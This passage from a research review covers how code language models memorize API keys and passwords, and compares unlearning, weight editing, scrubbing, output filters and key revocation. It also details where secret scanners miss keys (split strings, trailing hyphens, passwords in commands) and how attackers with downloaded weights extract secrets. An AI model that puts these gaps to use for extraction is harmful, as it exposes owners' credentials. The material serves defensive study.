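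L_NPO = −log σ(−β log(p / p₀)),

where p is the text's current probability, p₀ its original probability and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The push weakens as p falls. With β = 0.1, it is down to about 0.2% of its initial strength once thirty tokens have each become ten times less likely.

The researchers' own method, PROD, gives the model a fixed target instead. Suppose that after `maps_key = "` the model gives `fern` a probability of 0.80, `YOUR` 0.10, a closing quotation mark 0.06 and `TODO` 0.04. PROD sets `fern` to zero and scales up the rest to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. It then keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 0.80, which removes `TODO`, and scales up again to give `YOUR` 0.625 and the quotation mark 0.375. Training moves the model towards these probabilities and can settle at them, because they minimize the loss.

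PROD balanced forgetting and programming ability better than existing methods, and three developers preferred its output in 76% to 92% of comparisons. Jiang and colleagues tested it on copyrighted files, insecure code and outdated functions, not on credentials. Models lost more ability when they were made to forget longer passages. Keys are short, so this finding supports CodeEraser's approach of targeting only the secret.

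Removing outdated functions has become a common test of unlearning in code models. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) compared several methods on four software libraries and found the same conflict. Gradient ascent and other aggressive methods suppressed more of the old functions, while NPO and a related method preserved more of the models' other behaviour. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (Tran, Vu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning is not selective enough for this task. For code that describes computer chips, *CircuitGuard* (2025) cites evidence that a variant of NPO and a method that changes internal representations balance removal and preservation better than aggressive gradient methods.

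These results transfer only partly to secrets. An outdated function appears in many different programs and has a replacement that the model should learn to use instead, whereas the only correct replacement for a key is a placeholder or a run-time lookup. Forgetting half of a key is also enough to make it useless.

### Editing the weights directly

A developer can find and change the weights that produce a secret instead of training the model to forget it. *DEPN* (2023) scores each neuron by how much it contributes to private output and sets the strongest contributors to zero. For a batch of texts, it finds the neurons that contribute most to each text and selects those that appear most often. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) uses a similar search to find neurons that leak private data in several human languages.

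Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, tried weight editing on passwords. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a general language model, for 200 passes over customer-support messages mixed with 200 passwords from a public list, and recovered 37 of the passwords. They then identified the layer that reacted most strongly to passwords and changed its weights with a method called ROME:

W′ = W + s·v·kᵀ.

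Here k is the layer's average input for the passwords, v is the average difference between its response to the real passwords and to altered ones, and s sets the strength of the edit.

| | Passwords recovered | Next-word accuracy on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 37 | 40% |
| s = 0.01 | 5 | 32% |
| s = 0.1 | 0 | 10% |

Further training on ordinary text raised the 10% to only 19%. The accuracy figures are rough because they come from a handful of samples, but a drop to a quarter of the original is large enough to take seriously. The researchers averaged all the passwords into a single edit, which may have made it less precise than it needed to be. Common passwords are also easy to guess, so some of the 37 may not have come from the fine-tuning data.

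Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, got much better results with email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses. They worked on GPT-J, a general model with six billion parameters and public training data. Their method first finds an internal state that would lead the model to write a harmless dummy value. It then estimates how much each layer contributes to the leak and spreads the change across the layers accordingly. For each layer, the update is

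Δ = (V* − V₀*) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K* holds the layer's inputs for prompts that cause leaks, V₀* its current outputs, V* the desired ones, and K₀ its inputs for ordinary text. The last factor limits the damage. In a version with single numbers, let K* be 1 and the desired change in output be 2. If ordinary text uses the same input heavily, so that K₀K₀ᵀ is 9, the update is 2/10 = 0.2. If ordinary text hardly uses it and K₀K₀ᵀ is 0.1, the update is 2/1.1, or about 1.8.

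The edit reduced the number of leaks to five. The paper reports 2,655 leaks before the edit, but its detailed results add up to 2,179. The difference equals one of the entries, which the researchers probably counted twice. The total also combines prompts of three lengths, so it can include the same phone number three times. With the longest prompts alone, the model leaked 866 items before the edit. After the edit, its scores on three common-sense tests were unchanged, and it became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

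An API key is a fixed string, like a phone number, so this method might work for keys too. It could also work on larger batches than CodeEraser has handled without damaging the model. But Ruzzetti and colleagues didn't test credentials or programming ability, and small errors matter more in code than in prose. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) edits code models to replace insecure completions with secure ones, not to remove memorized keys.

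Researchers disagree about whether a developer needs to find where a model stores a secret. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, suggests using editing techniques to locate the information and unlearning to remove it. Ruzzetti and colleagues cite studies in which such searches did not help choose the right edit, and they change every layer instead. According to *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), an edit can also expose what it was supposed to remove.

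### Deletion requests and practical use

Whether unlearning satisfies a deletion request depends on what deletion means. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", reserves it for removing the influence of specific training data. The standard is a model retrained without that data. Much recent work only stops a model from producing certain outputs. FPF (2025), a report from a Future of Privacy Forum roundtable, defines the term more broadly, to cover changes to any part of an AI system, which can include its output filters.

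CodeEraser targets specific training samples but measures success by the model's output. It gives a key's owner part of what they want, a model that no longer outputs the key, but it doesn't prove that the model matches one retrained without the key. Privacy law also doesn't cover many credentials. A personal password may be personal data, but a company's API key often isn't, so its owner may have no legal right to demand removal.

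The developer also has to know what to remove. An owner can send the secret, which creates another copy, or name the repository that contained it. Chu and colleagues chose their training corpus partly because it records each file's repository, which lets them simulate requests that name a repository. Most model developers don't publish such records, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether a request is relevant to a given model.

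*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes a hypothetical public service in which users submit requests and the developer releases a corrected model. It lists obstacles including requests that arrive one after another, damage to the model's other abilities, and the difficulty of verifying that the data is gone. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly reported using unlearning to remove credentials from a production model.

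## The case for revoking the credential

Revocation makes a memorized key useless without any change to the model. If Fernmap cancels `fern_Q7XK2M9TVB4HZ83D`, its servers will reject the string, whether it comes from a completion, an old commit or a downloaded copy of the training data. The model may keep outputting the key for years, but this can no longer harm the key's owner.

A model can learn a key from public code only after a developer has published it, often months later. In the meantime, anyone could have copied the key from the repository. On this view, cleaning the corpus, filtering completions and unlearning each deal with one copy of a string that was already public. Push protection, by contrast, keeps the key from becoming public, but it can't help after the key has been published.

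Copies of a leaked credential can also spread too widely for anyone to remove them all. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes a key for Infura, a blockchain service, that someone pasted into a single ChatGPT conversation. A collection of chat logs included the conversation, and the key ended up in 1,131 public datasets. Infura could make all those copies useless by revoking the key.

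Unlike revoking a credential, taking down its original source doesn't stop it from working. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a US government contractor's employee exposed passwords and Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys in a GitHub repository called "Private CISA", named after the federal cybersecurity agency. The account went offline soon after the agency heard about it, but the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours.

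### How a host and an issuer cancel a key

GitHub runs a partner programme for companies that issue keys. To join, Fernmap would give GitHub a pattern for its keys and the address of a server that accepts reports. When GitHub finds a match in a public repository or a public package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, it sends Fernmap the string, its type and its location. GitHub signs each report so that Fernmap can reject forgeries. Fernmap then looks up the key in its own records. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* recommends treating every reported key as compromised but leaves the response to the issuer. According to *Secret scanning for partners*, the issuer can revoke the key, replace it or contact the owner.

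GitHub also advises issuers to build a 32-bit checksum into their keys. The checksum is a short code calculated from the rest of the key, and a random string has only about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of carrying the right one. A scanner can therefore discard false matches without contacting the issuer. The same test would rule out most of the keys that a model invents.

Some issuers cancel reported keys at once. Highnote, a payments company, revokes the token and helps the customer generate a new one, according to GitHub (2023). GitHub also revokes its own access tokens when they leak publicly. GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) adds that users can report a compromised token from an alert, and GitHub will revoke it and email the owner. It suggests replacing the token first so programs that rely on it don't break.

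AWS restricts an exposed key instead of cancelling it. It attaches a policy to the key's user account, and AWS lists the actions the policy denies, such as starting new servers and creating further keys. The key still works for anything else the account has permission to do. ThreatCluster's *AWS Security makes an inscrutable choice* quotes AWS's aim of limiting fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources". The columnist thinks this is the wrong choice because a thief with a working key can do far more damage than an interrupted service.

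Interruptions can be serious, though. An error in rotating a secret took Microsoft's cloud, Azure, down for 14 hours in 2021, according to *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022). To rotate a key safely, its owner creates a second key, moves every program to it, checks that nothing still uses the first, and only then cancels the first. The consultancy that gave 40 clients the same Fernmap key would have to change 40 configuration files, and the leaked key would work until all 40 were changed. GitGuardian finds that keys are also stored in build systems, container images and suppliers' software, which leads many teams to do nothing for fear of breaking something.

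### Credentials that expire on their own

Revocation requires someone to notice the leak, but a short-lived credential expires on its own. With short-lived credentials, the maps program has no permanent key. The platform it runs on confirms its identity, Fernmap issues a token that lasts an hour, and the program requests another before the hour is up. If a developer commits the token, it will have expired long before anyone trains a model on the file. Developers also have less reason to hard-code a token, because the program would fail within the hour.

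GitGuardian recommends a framework for such identities called SPIFFE and its open-source implementation, SPIRE. They don't remove every permanent secret, because a program on a platform that can't verify its identity needs some other proof. If that proof is a stored password or key, it can leak too.

Where keys can't expire, practitioners advise replacing them regularly. If a key is replaced every 90 days and leaks at a random moment, it will keep working for another 45 days on average. Issuers and owners can also limit what a key can do, for example by accepting it only from certain web addresses or capping its daily use. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* mentions a leaked AWS key that let an attacker start 140 servers and run up a $6,000 bill overnight.

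### How long leaked keys keep working

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it first found them in public commits. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Nearly 70% of the 2022 group had still worked a year earlier, so only about one in twelve of those stopped working during 2025. In contrast, nearly a quarter of the secrets found in 2025 had stopped working by January. If the groups are similar, most revocation happens early, and a secret that still works after a year is likely to work for another.

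GitGuardian sometimes shortens this result to say that 64% of secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid. The figure covers only secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed were working, so it excludes keys that issuers cancelled before GitGuardian checked them. GitGuardian doesn't give the size of the groups, and it sells tools for finding and managing secrets.

AWS keys appear to last even longer. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys still worked on 10 August 2026. The company had collected 431,875 findings since August 2022, covering 64,024 different keys, and had enough data to retest 10,616 of them, according to Techzine. All the retested keys had passed an earlier check, so the 88% has the same bias as GitGuardian's figures. The company published the result alongside the launch of a product for analysing AWS keys.

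eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* reports that the median age of the live keys was about five years, counted from their creation, not from the leak. This figure covers the 2,903 keys whose creation dates the researchers could retrieve. AWS had already applied a restrictive policy to 929 of the 7,590 ordinary user accounts with live keys. ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* notes that 112 of the 929 had a version of the policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023. The owners of those 112 accounts had left the keys in place for at least three years after AWS flagged them.

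Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, measured what happens when the owners of exposed keys are warned. The researchers work at universities, and a gift from Google partly funded the study. They searched a September 2025 archive of about ten million websites, including the scripts that a browser loads, and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers then emailed the owners and rechecked the websites and keys.

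| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two rows start from different totals, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks. Within two weeks, owners had removed half of the keys but revoked only about a quarter. Many of the removed keys later reappeared, which the researchers attribute to accidents. After almost six months, 56% of the keys still worked. Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys but only one Telegram key.

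Revoking a leaked key is effective, but many owners don't do it. These studies show that many leaked keys stay live for years, often long enough for several generations of models to train on them. They don't show what share of all leaked keys gets revoked, because each study began with keys that still worked.

### Deleted, private and ownerless secrets

A key can survive in a model after its owner deletes the repository or makes it private. The security company Lasso (2025) found a related problem in Microsoft Copilot, a chat assistant separate from GitHub Copilot. Lasso listed repositories that had once been public and could still retrieve 20,580 of them from Bing's cache. These contained more than 300 keys and other secrets, according to Lasso's account in the AI Incident Database. The finding shows that a deleted key can remain retrievable, though it isn't evidence of memorization, because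 the assistant was reading cached pages and not recalling its training data. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that Lasso's co-founder advised owners to rotate or revoke their keys.

The claim that a leak came before the model does not hold for data that was never public. If a company fine-tunes a model on private code, or a developer trains one on users' chats and editor sessions, a completion may be the first time an outsider sees the key. GitHub reports keys to issuers only when it finds them in public code. In a private repository, it alerts the administrators and the person who committed the key, and only if scanning is on. Keys also leak outside code. GitGuardian found that 28% of its customers' incidents in 2025 arose entirely in tools such as Slack and Jira. A company can scan its own data before training and revoke any keys it finds,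 but a user whose chat enters a training set has to remember pasting a key into it.

Many secrets have no outside issuer. If a company chooses the password for its own database, GitHub has nobody to notify. GitGuardian's customers have 1.3 million secrets that it can't check automatically, and it rates 17,000 of them as critical. Some of these secrets have an issuer, but GitGuardian hasn't built a check for them. The owner can still change a password that has no outside issuer, but a person who uses `rover-fern` for a database, an email account and a shop has to change it in all three places.

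An issuer can help when the owner of a leaked credential doesn't respond. Private keys for websites have no issuer, but a certificate authority signs the certificate that ties a key to a website. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public records of certificates. They matched 4.5% of the keys to trusted certificates, about 2,600 of which were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian emailed 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% replied. The certificate authorities then revoked the certificates. The other 95.5% of the keys had no known certificate to revoke.

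Owners often don't know about the leak. Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged a warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had been unaware that their credentials were exposed. Others knew but misjudged the danger. One developer of firmware for radio transmitters said his exposed GitHub token could only read public code, then found it had full access. Ayrey considers it unrealistic to write to the owners of every key he found and asks issuers to offer bulk revocation instead. The best case for revocation therefore depends on issuers acting without waiting for owners and accepting that some customers' programs will stop working.

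### What a model adds to a public leak

How much these objections matter depends on how much access a model adds for someone who could already search public code. For a person who wants any working key, it probably adds very little. Ayrey scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, and found 221,303 different live keys. The Stack, BigCode's collection of source code, and its copies contained 51,571 of them. By comparison, Nie and colleagues extracted 1,076 real secrets from five models, and some of those may no longer have worked.

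Ayrey works for Truffle Security, which benefits from reporting large numbers of live keys. Demir and colleagues criticise the company's earlier scan of Common Crawl for not separating sensitive keys from those that are safe to publish, and the new count may have the same problem. But even if nine in ten of the live keys in The Stack and its copies were harmless, more than 5,000 would still be sensitive, and anyone can download the data.

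The comparison says nothing about keys that survive only in a model, because extraction studies mostly confirm keys by searching GitHub. A study could settle the question by sorting secrets into three sets. Let E be the memorized secrets that researchers extract from a model, L the secrets that still work, and P the secrets that anyone can find in public code, web archives or downloadable datasets on the same day. The access that the model adds is

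A = |(E ∩ L) \ P|,

the number of live, extracted secrets that are no longer public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers extract 500 memorized secrets, that 60 still work and that 57 of those are still public. Then A is 3, and the model adds access to 5% of the live secrets it reveals.

For a commercial model, the study would need the developer to check the strings against the training data and the issuers to check which keys still work. The researchers then wouldn't have to log in with anyone's credentials. When GitHub's partners return a verdict on a reported key, they can already identify it by its hash instead of sending the key again.

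If A were close to zero for models trained on public code, developers could reasonably put most of their effort into getting leaked keys revoked. If A were large, they would be justified in filtering or unlearning those keys until the issuers cancel them. The study should also measure how long it takes to find each key without the model. Few people would come across a key in an obscure public repository, but a model might suggest it to someone who wasn't looking for it.

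## Which leaks each approach misses

Scanning, scrubbing and unlearning all depend on identifying which strings are secrets. This is usually done by a detector, and the three approaches often use the same kind. Chu and colleagues drew CodeEraser's forget sets from strings found by detect-secrets, the pattern-based scanner that BigCode used in its first scrubbing pipeline. If detect-secrets misses the password `rover-fern` in a configuration file, a scrubbing pipeline built on it leaves the password in the training data, unlearning based on its results doesn't remove the password from the model, and an output filter with the same rules doesn't block it.

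Chu and colleagues acknowledge that patterns catch only some secrets. They argue that adding other detectors is unlikely to change their main finding, that code models memorize a lot of sensitive data. They are probably right, but passwords that the patterns miss remain unprotected.

An owner who knows about a leak can report the secret directly instead of relying on the detector. A developer could also search for strings to which a model assigns low probability, since random keys are hard to predict. Chu and colleagues reject this method for code because it would flag programmers' unusual variable names, while some real keys are predictable enough to escape. It would do worst on memorized keys, which most need removing, because the model has learned to predict them and the search would skip them.

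### How much scanners find

Much of the research on detectors relies on one benchmark, *SecretBench*. To build it, Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) ran the scanners TruffleHog and Gitleaks over 818 public repositories and collected 97,479 candidate strings. Two of the researchers judged every candidate by hand and labelled 15,084 as true secrets, including 5,789 private keys but only 150 passwords. When the researchers asked developers about a sample of the labels, 44 of the 56 who replied fully agreed, six disagreed and six weren't sure.

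*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on this benchmark, six of which are shown in the table. "Found once" is the share of distinct secrets that a scanner reported anywhere in the right repository, and "every copy" is the share of all occurrences that it reported in the right place. The last two columns, like "found once", count distinct secrets.

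| Scanner | Precision | Found once | Every copy | Passwords | Database and server addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 75% | 36% | 3% | 23% | 67% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 86% | 85% | 41% |
| Commercial X (unnamed vendor) | 25% | 48% | 22% | 57% | 60% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 19% | 46% | 23% | 15% | 59% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 31% | 17% | 98% |
| SpectralOps | under 1% | 67% | not measured | 55% | 53% |

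These results are for versions from 2023 or earlier. No scanner combined high precision with high recall, and the best one for passwords was the worst of the six for database and server addresses. The study left out detect-secrets because its output doesn't show secrets in plain text. The closest figure for that scanner comes from BigCode, whose first pipeline found slightly more than half of 34 keys.

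The two overall recall figures matter for different defences. An issuer can revoke a key after finding it once, but a corpus builder has to remove every copy. GitHub's scanner had far lower recall when every copy was counted, although part of the drop may come from grouping repeated secrets under one alert.

Basak and colleagues traced missed secrets to faulty patterns, missing rules for some services, and skipped file types. For example, ggshield ignored HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most true secrets.

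The recall figures are also probably too high, because the benchmark contains only secrets that TruffleHog or Gitleaks had found. In the comparison, Gitleaks found 51 of the 60 distinct passwords and TruffleHog found 10. If at least one of the two scanners found each password, both found only about one of the same passwords. Such a small overlap suggests that both missed other passwords, though the overlap would also be small if their rules target different kinds of passwords.

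*AssetHarvester* (2024) presents a tool that follows values through a program to find the database each secret opens. The tool found 86 secrets that were missing from SecretBench. It had 90% recall, while the nine older scanners tested each had less than 41%.

### Detectors that use language models

Recent detectors score much higher. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used patterns to select candidates, then had a language model judge each one from the surrounding code. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached 93% precision and 95% recall. A fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters reached an F1 of 98.5%.

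The language model can only reject candidates that the patterns find, so the 95% recall doesn't count secrets the patterns miss. The precision figure comes from a test with equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings, but SecretBench has about 5.5 harmless strings for every secret. At the same error rates, GPT-4o's precision on the full benchmark would fall to about 72%.

A trained detector can also memorize its benchmark. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) reports that 69% of the candidates in SecretBench have exactly the same surrounding code as at least one other candidate. A random split puts many of these duplicates in both the training and test data. Soltaniani and Ghafari retrained several detectors on part of the benchmark and measured how recall changed under stricter tests.

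| Detector | Duplicates left in | Exact duplicates removed | Tested only on unique code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 86% | 71% | 56% |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 94% | 84% | 79% |
| GraphCodeBERT (a transformer trained on code) | 98% | 96% | 92% |

Rahman and colleagues don't list duplicate removal among their preparation steps, so their fine-tuned model may have benefited in the same way. GPT-4o wasn't trained on their split, so this objection applies less to its score.

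*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reports an F1 13% higher than the previous best on the CredData benchmark. But its classifier's eight categories are all types of credential, so as described, it sorts strings that another tool has already selected and doesn't find them in a file.

Language models also miss secrets when they search text directly. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) describes a benchmark of 194 credentials from live web applications. A language model proposed most of them, but analysts manually found 27 that it had missed, so the model found at most 86%. *SecretSifter* (2026) tests a detector on similar traffic and warns that the detector's recall may not carry over to other organizations, because it was developed with knowledge of the credentials used at the organization that supplied the test data.

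Small changes around a key can cause a pattern to miss it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from scanners' own rules and put them in different places in code. Her own scanner detected at least 99.8% of the keys in ten contexts, but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Many patterns end with `\b`, which requires a letter, digit or underscore on one side and some other character on the other. A hyphen followed by a quotation mark doesn't meet this requirement, so some rules miss the whole key and others match a shortened version. In one affected format, about one key in 64 ends in a hyphen.

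Gitleaks had a different fault. Its rules list the characters that may follow a key, and when a different character followed, Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it could otherwise detect. TruffleHog had neither fault but recognised the fewest key types.

### Passwords in saved commands

In 2026, the security company Apiiro tested scanners on secrets that mostly lack a distinctive format, taken from Claude Code settings files. Claude Code asks permission before it runs most commands. If the user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the agent can save the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. Apiiro searched public GitHub for these files and found 1,122 with at least one real secret, according to iTnews. Gitleaks flagged 564 of them (50%) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%). Both missed 215 (19%).

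Both scanners flagged 300 files, and another 607 triggered only one of them. Running both raised the share of flagged files from 57% to 81%. If the scanners had missed files independently, about 238 would have escaped both. The actual figure was 215, which suggests that the scanners largely miss different files.

An invented command shows why these files are hard to scan:

```
PGPASSWORD=rover-fern psql routes
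```

Secret scanners can miss the password here, which is passed to a database program. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro as saying that scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, and this password is neither. Database passwords made up 379 of the 1,379 distinct secrets in the files (27%), while only 23 were AWS keys. In SecretBench, passwords of all kinds made up 1% of the secrets.

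AI coding agents create new places for secrets to leak. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports an earlier search that found live credentials in 33 of 428 Claude Code settings files in published packages. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that existing detectors don't cover credentials in an agent's plain-language instructions or in program output that the agent reads.

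Apiiro's sample consists of public files that could enter a training corpus, so it is more relevant to scrubbing than to output filtering. It doesn't show how many memorized secrets a filter would miss in model output. The results count files, so a scanner that misses one secret still succeeds if it flags another in the same file. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, and its total excludes any that its own search missed.

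### Six cases

The invented cases below show how these gaps affect each approach. The output filter and the scrubbing pipeline both use patterns, entropy and surrounding words, and the unlearning method is CodeEraser.

| Case | Output filter | Deduplication | Scrubbing | Unlearning | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formatted key in one file | Catches it | No effect | Usually removes it | Works if listed | Works once reported |
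| Documentation key with thousands of copies | Blocks it, usually needlessly | Removes some copies | Leaves some copies | Works if listed, for little gain | Usually unnecessary |
| Password in a database address | Depends on the rules | No effect | Depends on the rules | Works if listed | Owner must change it |
| Key split across two lines | Probably misses it | No effect | Leaves at least half | Needs the split version | Works if the owner knows |
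| Key in private fine-tuning data | Catches it if installed | Little effect | Works only on the private data | Works, but retraining may be easier | Works, but no automatic report |
| Invented string that looks like a key | False alarm | Nothing to remove | Nothing to remove | Nothing to forget | Nothing to cancel |

The well-formatted key is the easiest case. `fern_Q7XK2M9TVB4HZ83D` matches Fernmap's pattern wherever it appears, so a scanner can catch it when someone pushes the code, in the corpus or in a completion. Deduplication can't help because there is only one copy. The developer can make the model unlearn the key, but first has to find out that the model stored it. Revocation works as soon as Fernmap or the owner learns of the leak.

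Suppose Fernmap's documentation contains the sample key `fern_K4WP8ZC1NR6YD27J`, which grants no access, and 5,000 public files include it. The key looks random, so the output filter blocks it unless someone adds an exception. Deduplication removes copies of the documentation page but leaves the key in programs that otherwise differ. A scrubbing pipeline that finds 81% of the copies leaves 950, enough for a model to memorize the key. Unlearning can still remove it, perhaps with little harm to the model's programming ability. When Chu and colleagues unlearned groups of 16 samples from CodeParrot, the model's programming scores fell less for samples with at least 50 copies, or with fewer than ten, than for those in between.

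A harmless key left in a model can become a secret later. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises an example from Truffle Security. For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets, but its Gemini service now accepts the same keys. Anyone with a key that works with Gemini can read files the key's owner uploaded. Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 such keys on public websites. A corpus builder who had exempted Google keys as harmless would have no way to remove them from models already released, but Google or the owners could still restrict or cancel the keys.

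The third case is a human-chosen password in a database address:

```
db_url = "postgres://maps:rover-fern@db.fernmap.example/routes"
```

A password inside a database or server address has no format of its own, so scanners rely on the format of the address to find it. TruffleHog found 65 of the 66 distinct secrets in SecretBench's category for these addresses, and Gitleaks found 27. What the filter and the scrubbing pipeline catch therefore depends heavily on which scanner they use. If the model writes the same password in a command or a login form, scanners can't use the address to find it. The owner can report the password for unlearning, but changing it is quicker and makes every copy of the old password useless.

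Programmers sometimes split long strings to keep lines short. Python joins these two parts into one key when the program runs:

```
maps_key = ("fern_Q7XK2M9T"
            "VB4HZ83D")
```

Fernmap's pattern requires sixteen capital letters or digits in a row after the prefix, so it misses a key split into two parts with eight of those characters in each. An entropy check might flag the first part, but BigCode's rules would still leave the second because they ignore detected keys with fewer than nine characters. Removing the first part would be enough to protect the key, since the eight missing characters allow about 2.8 trillion combinations. If the detector misses both parts, a model can memorize the split key and reproduce it in a form that the output filter also misses.

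When a key is split across two lines of code, unlearning the joined key may not remove the split version, because the quotation marks and line break change the sequence of tokens. The developer has to find the original lines and unlearn those. Revocation works however the key is written, but GitHub automatically reports a key to its issuer only if it matches a pattern, so someone may have to notice a split key before it can be revoked.

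In the fifth case, a company fine-tunes an open model on its own repositories, and one file contains a working Fernmap key. The original developer's scrubbing can't catch the key, because it entered the training data only during fine-tuning. The company has to scrub its own data and install its own output filter. Deduplication does little if the key occurs only once, and the model can still memorize it over several passes through a small dataset.

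The company has the original model and the data, so removing the key from the data and repeating the fine-tuning may be easier than unlearning the key. It should also revoke the key, since employees may have seen it in completions. GitHub won't tell Fernmap about a key in a private repository.

In the last case, the model invents `fern_T8RD5WQ2MX6BJ91K`, which Fernmap never issued. The right response is to do nothing or to suggest a placeholder. A format-based filter blocks the string, and the user loses one suggestion. Cleaning can't remove a string that was never in the data. Unlearning is the worst choice. Most of Copilot's plausible secrets matched nothing on GitHub, so a forget set made from such output would fill most of its limited space with strings that probably need no protection.

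### Which combinations help

Defences cover each other's gaps only if they miss different secrets. Suppose scrubbing, unlearning and the output filter each use a detector that misses 19% of keys. If the misses are independent, all three defences miss about 0.7% of keys (0.19³). If they share one detector that misses certain keys because of their form, all three miss the same keys, and the combined miss rate stays at 19%.

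The real figure would probably fall between the two. A single detector can miss a key in a training file but catch it in a completion, because the surrounding text has changed. It will miss a key in an unfamiliar format both times. Apiiro's results suggest using different scanners at different stages, such as TruffleHog for the corpus and Gitleaks for the output, or using both at each stage if the false alarms are tolerable.

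An output filter and revocation complement each other for well-formatted keys. The filter blocks the key until the issuer cancels it, and cancellation protects the owner when someone runs the model without the filter. They are less effective for the split key, because the filter and the automatic report to the issuer can both fail on the same pattern. Credentials that expire within an hour avoid this problem because nobody has to detect them.

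Deduplication and differential privacy don't need a secret detector, but neither protects the key that the consultancy copied into 40 otherwise different files. Scrubbing can remove that key if it finds one copy and then searches the whole corpus for the same string.

Human-chosen passwords remain the hardest to protect because detectors are least reliable at finding them and no issuer can revoke them. A list of passwords reported by their owners would help both unlearning and output filtering, but it would cover only leaks the owners know about, and those owners can already change their passwords.

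### A test with planted secrets

The evidence so far comes from different models, detectors and sets of secrets, so it can't show which defence misses the fewest leaks. To compare the defences directly, researchers could plant artificial secrets in one training corpus and test every defence on them. They would know each secret's type and number of copies, and they wouldn't need GitHub to tell memorized strings from invented ones.

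The corpus could include five types of secret: keys with a known prefix, keys without one, split keys, passwords in database addresses and passwords in commands. If 100 secrets of each type appeared once, another 100 appeared ten times and another 100 appeared 100 times, the corpus would contain 1,500 different secrets and 55,500 copies in total. Spread over the 5.3 million Python files that Chu and colleagues used, the copies would affect about 1% of the files.

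The researchers would train four models, one each on the untouched corpus, a deduplicated version, a scrubbed version and a version with both treatments. They would apply unlearning and an output filter to the first model, separately and together. For each type and frequency of secret, they would count how many each set-up still revealed in full. They would also leave some secrets from the same generator out of the corpus to measure how often a model guesses one by chance, which matters most for passwords.

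With 100 secrets in each group, a defence that let none through could still have a true leak rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The keys should also cover many formats, since five keys in each of twenty formats would test a detector better than 100 keys in one format. Mishra points out that a scanner usually treats all keys of one type alike, so 400 keys of ten types amount to only ten independent tests. For this reason, none of the differences in recall in her comparison was statistically significant.

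Revocation needs a separate measurement because it doesn't change the model. A willing issuer could create harmless test keys, let the researchers publish them in repositories, web pages and saved commands, and record how long each one kept working. The researchers could then check whether the kinds of planted secrets that the other defences missed were also the kinds that kept working longest.

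## Whether the defences hold against deliberate extraction

A defence that works against accidental leaks can fail when someone is trying to extract keys. If an output filter misses one memorized key in a hundred, a programmer who would otherwise see two such keys a year will see one about every fifty years. Someone who deliberately gets the model to produce 2,000 memorized keys will collect about 20.

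The operator of a hosted model can filter its output, limit queries and suspend accounts, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without these controls. They can also see the probability of every token, which makes extraction more efficient. Using these probabilities, Nie and colleagues recovered almost five times as many real secrets from open models as an earlier method did.

| Situation | Output filter | Unlearning | Scrubbing | Revocation |
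|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental leak, hosted model | Works for recognised secrets | Works in tests so far | Works for secrets it caught | Works |
| Deliberate extraction, hosted model | Misses altered text | Uncertain | Works for secrets it caught | Works |
| Accidental leak, downloaded model | Absent unless the user adds one | May fail after compression or fine-tuning | Works for secrets it caught | Works |
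| Deliberate extraction, downloaded model | Absent | Doubtful | Works for secrets it caught | Works |

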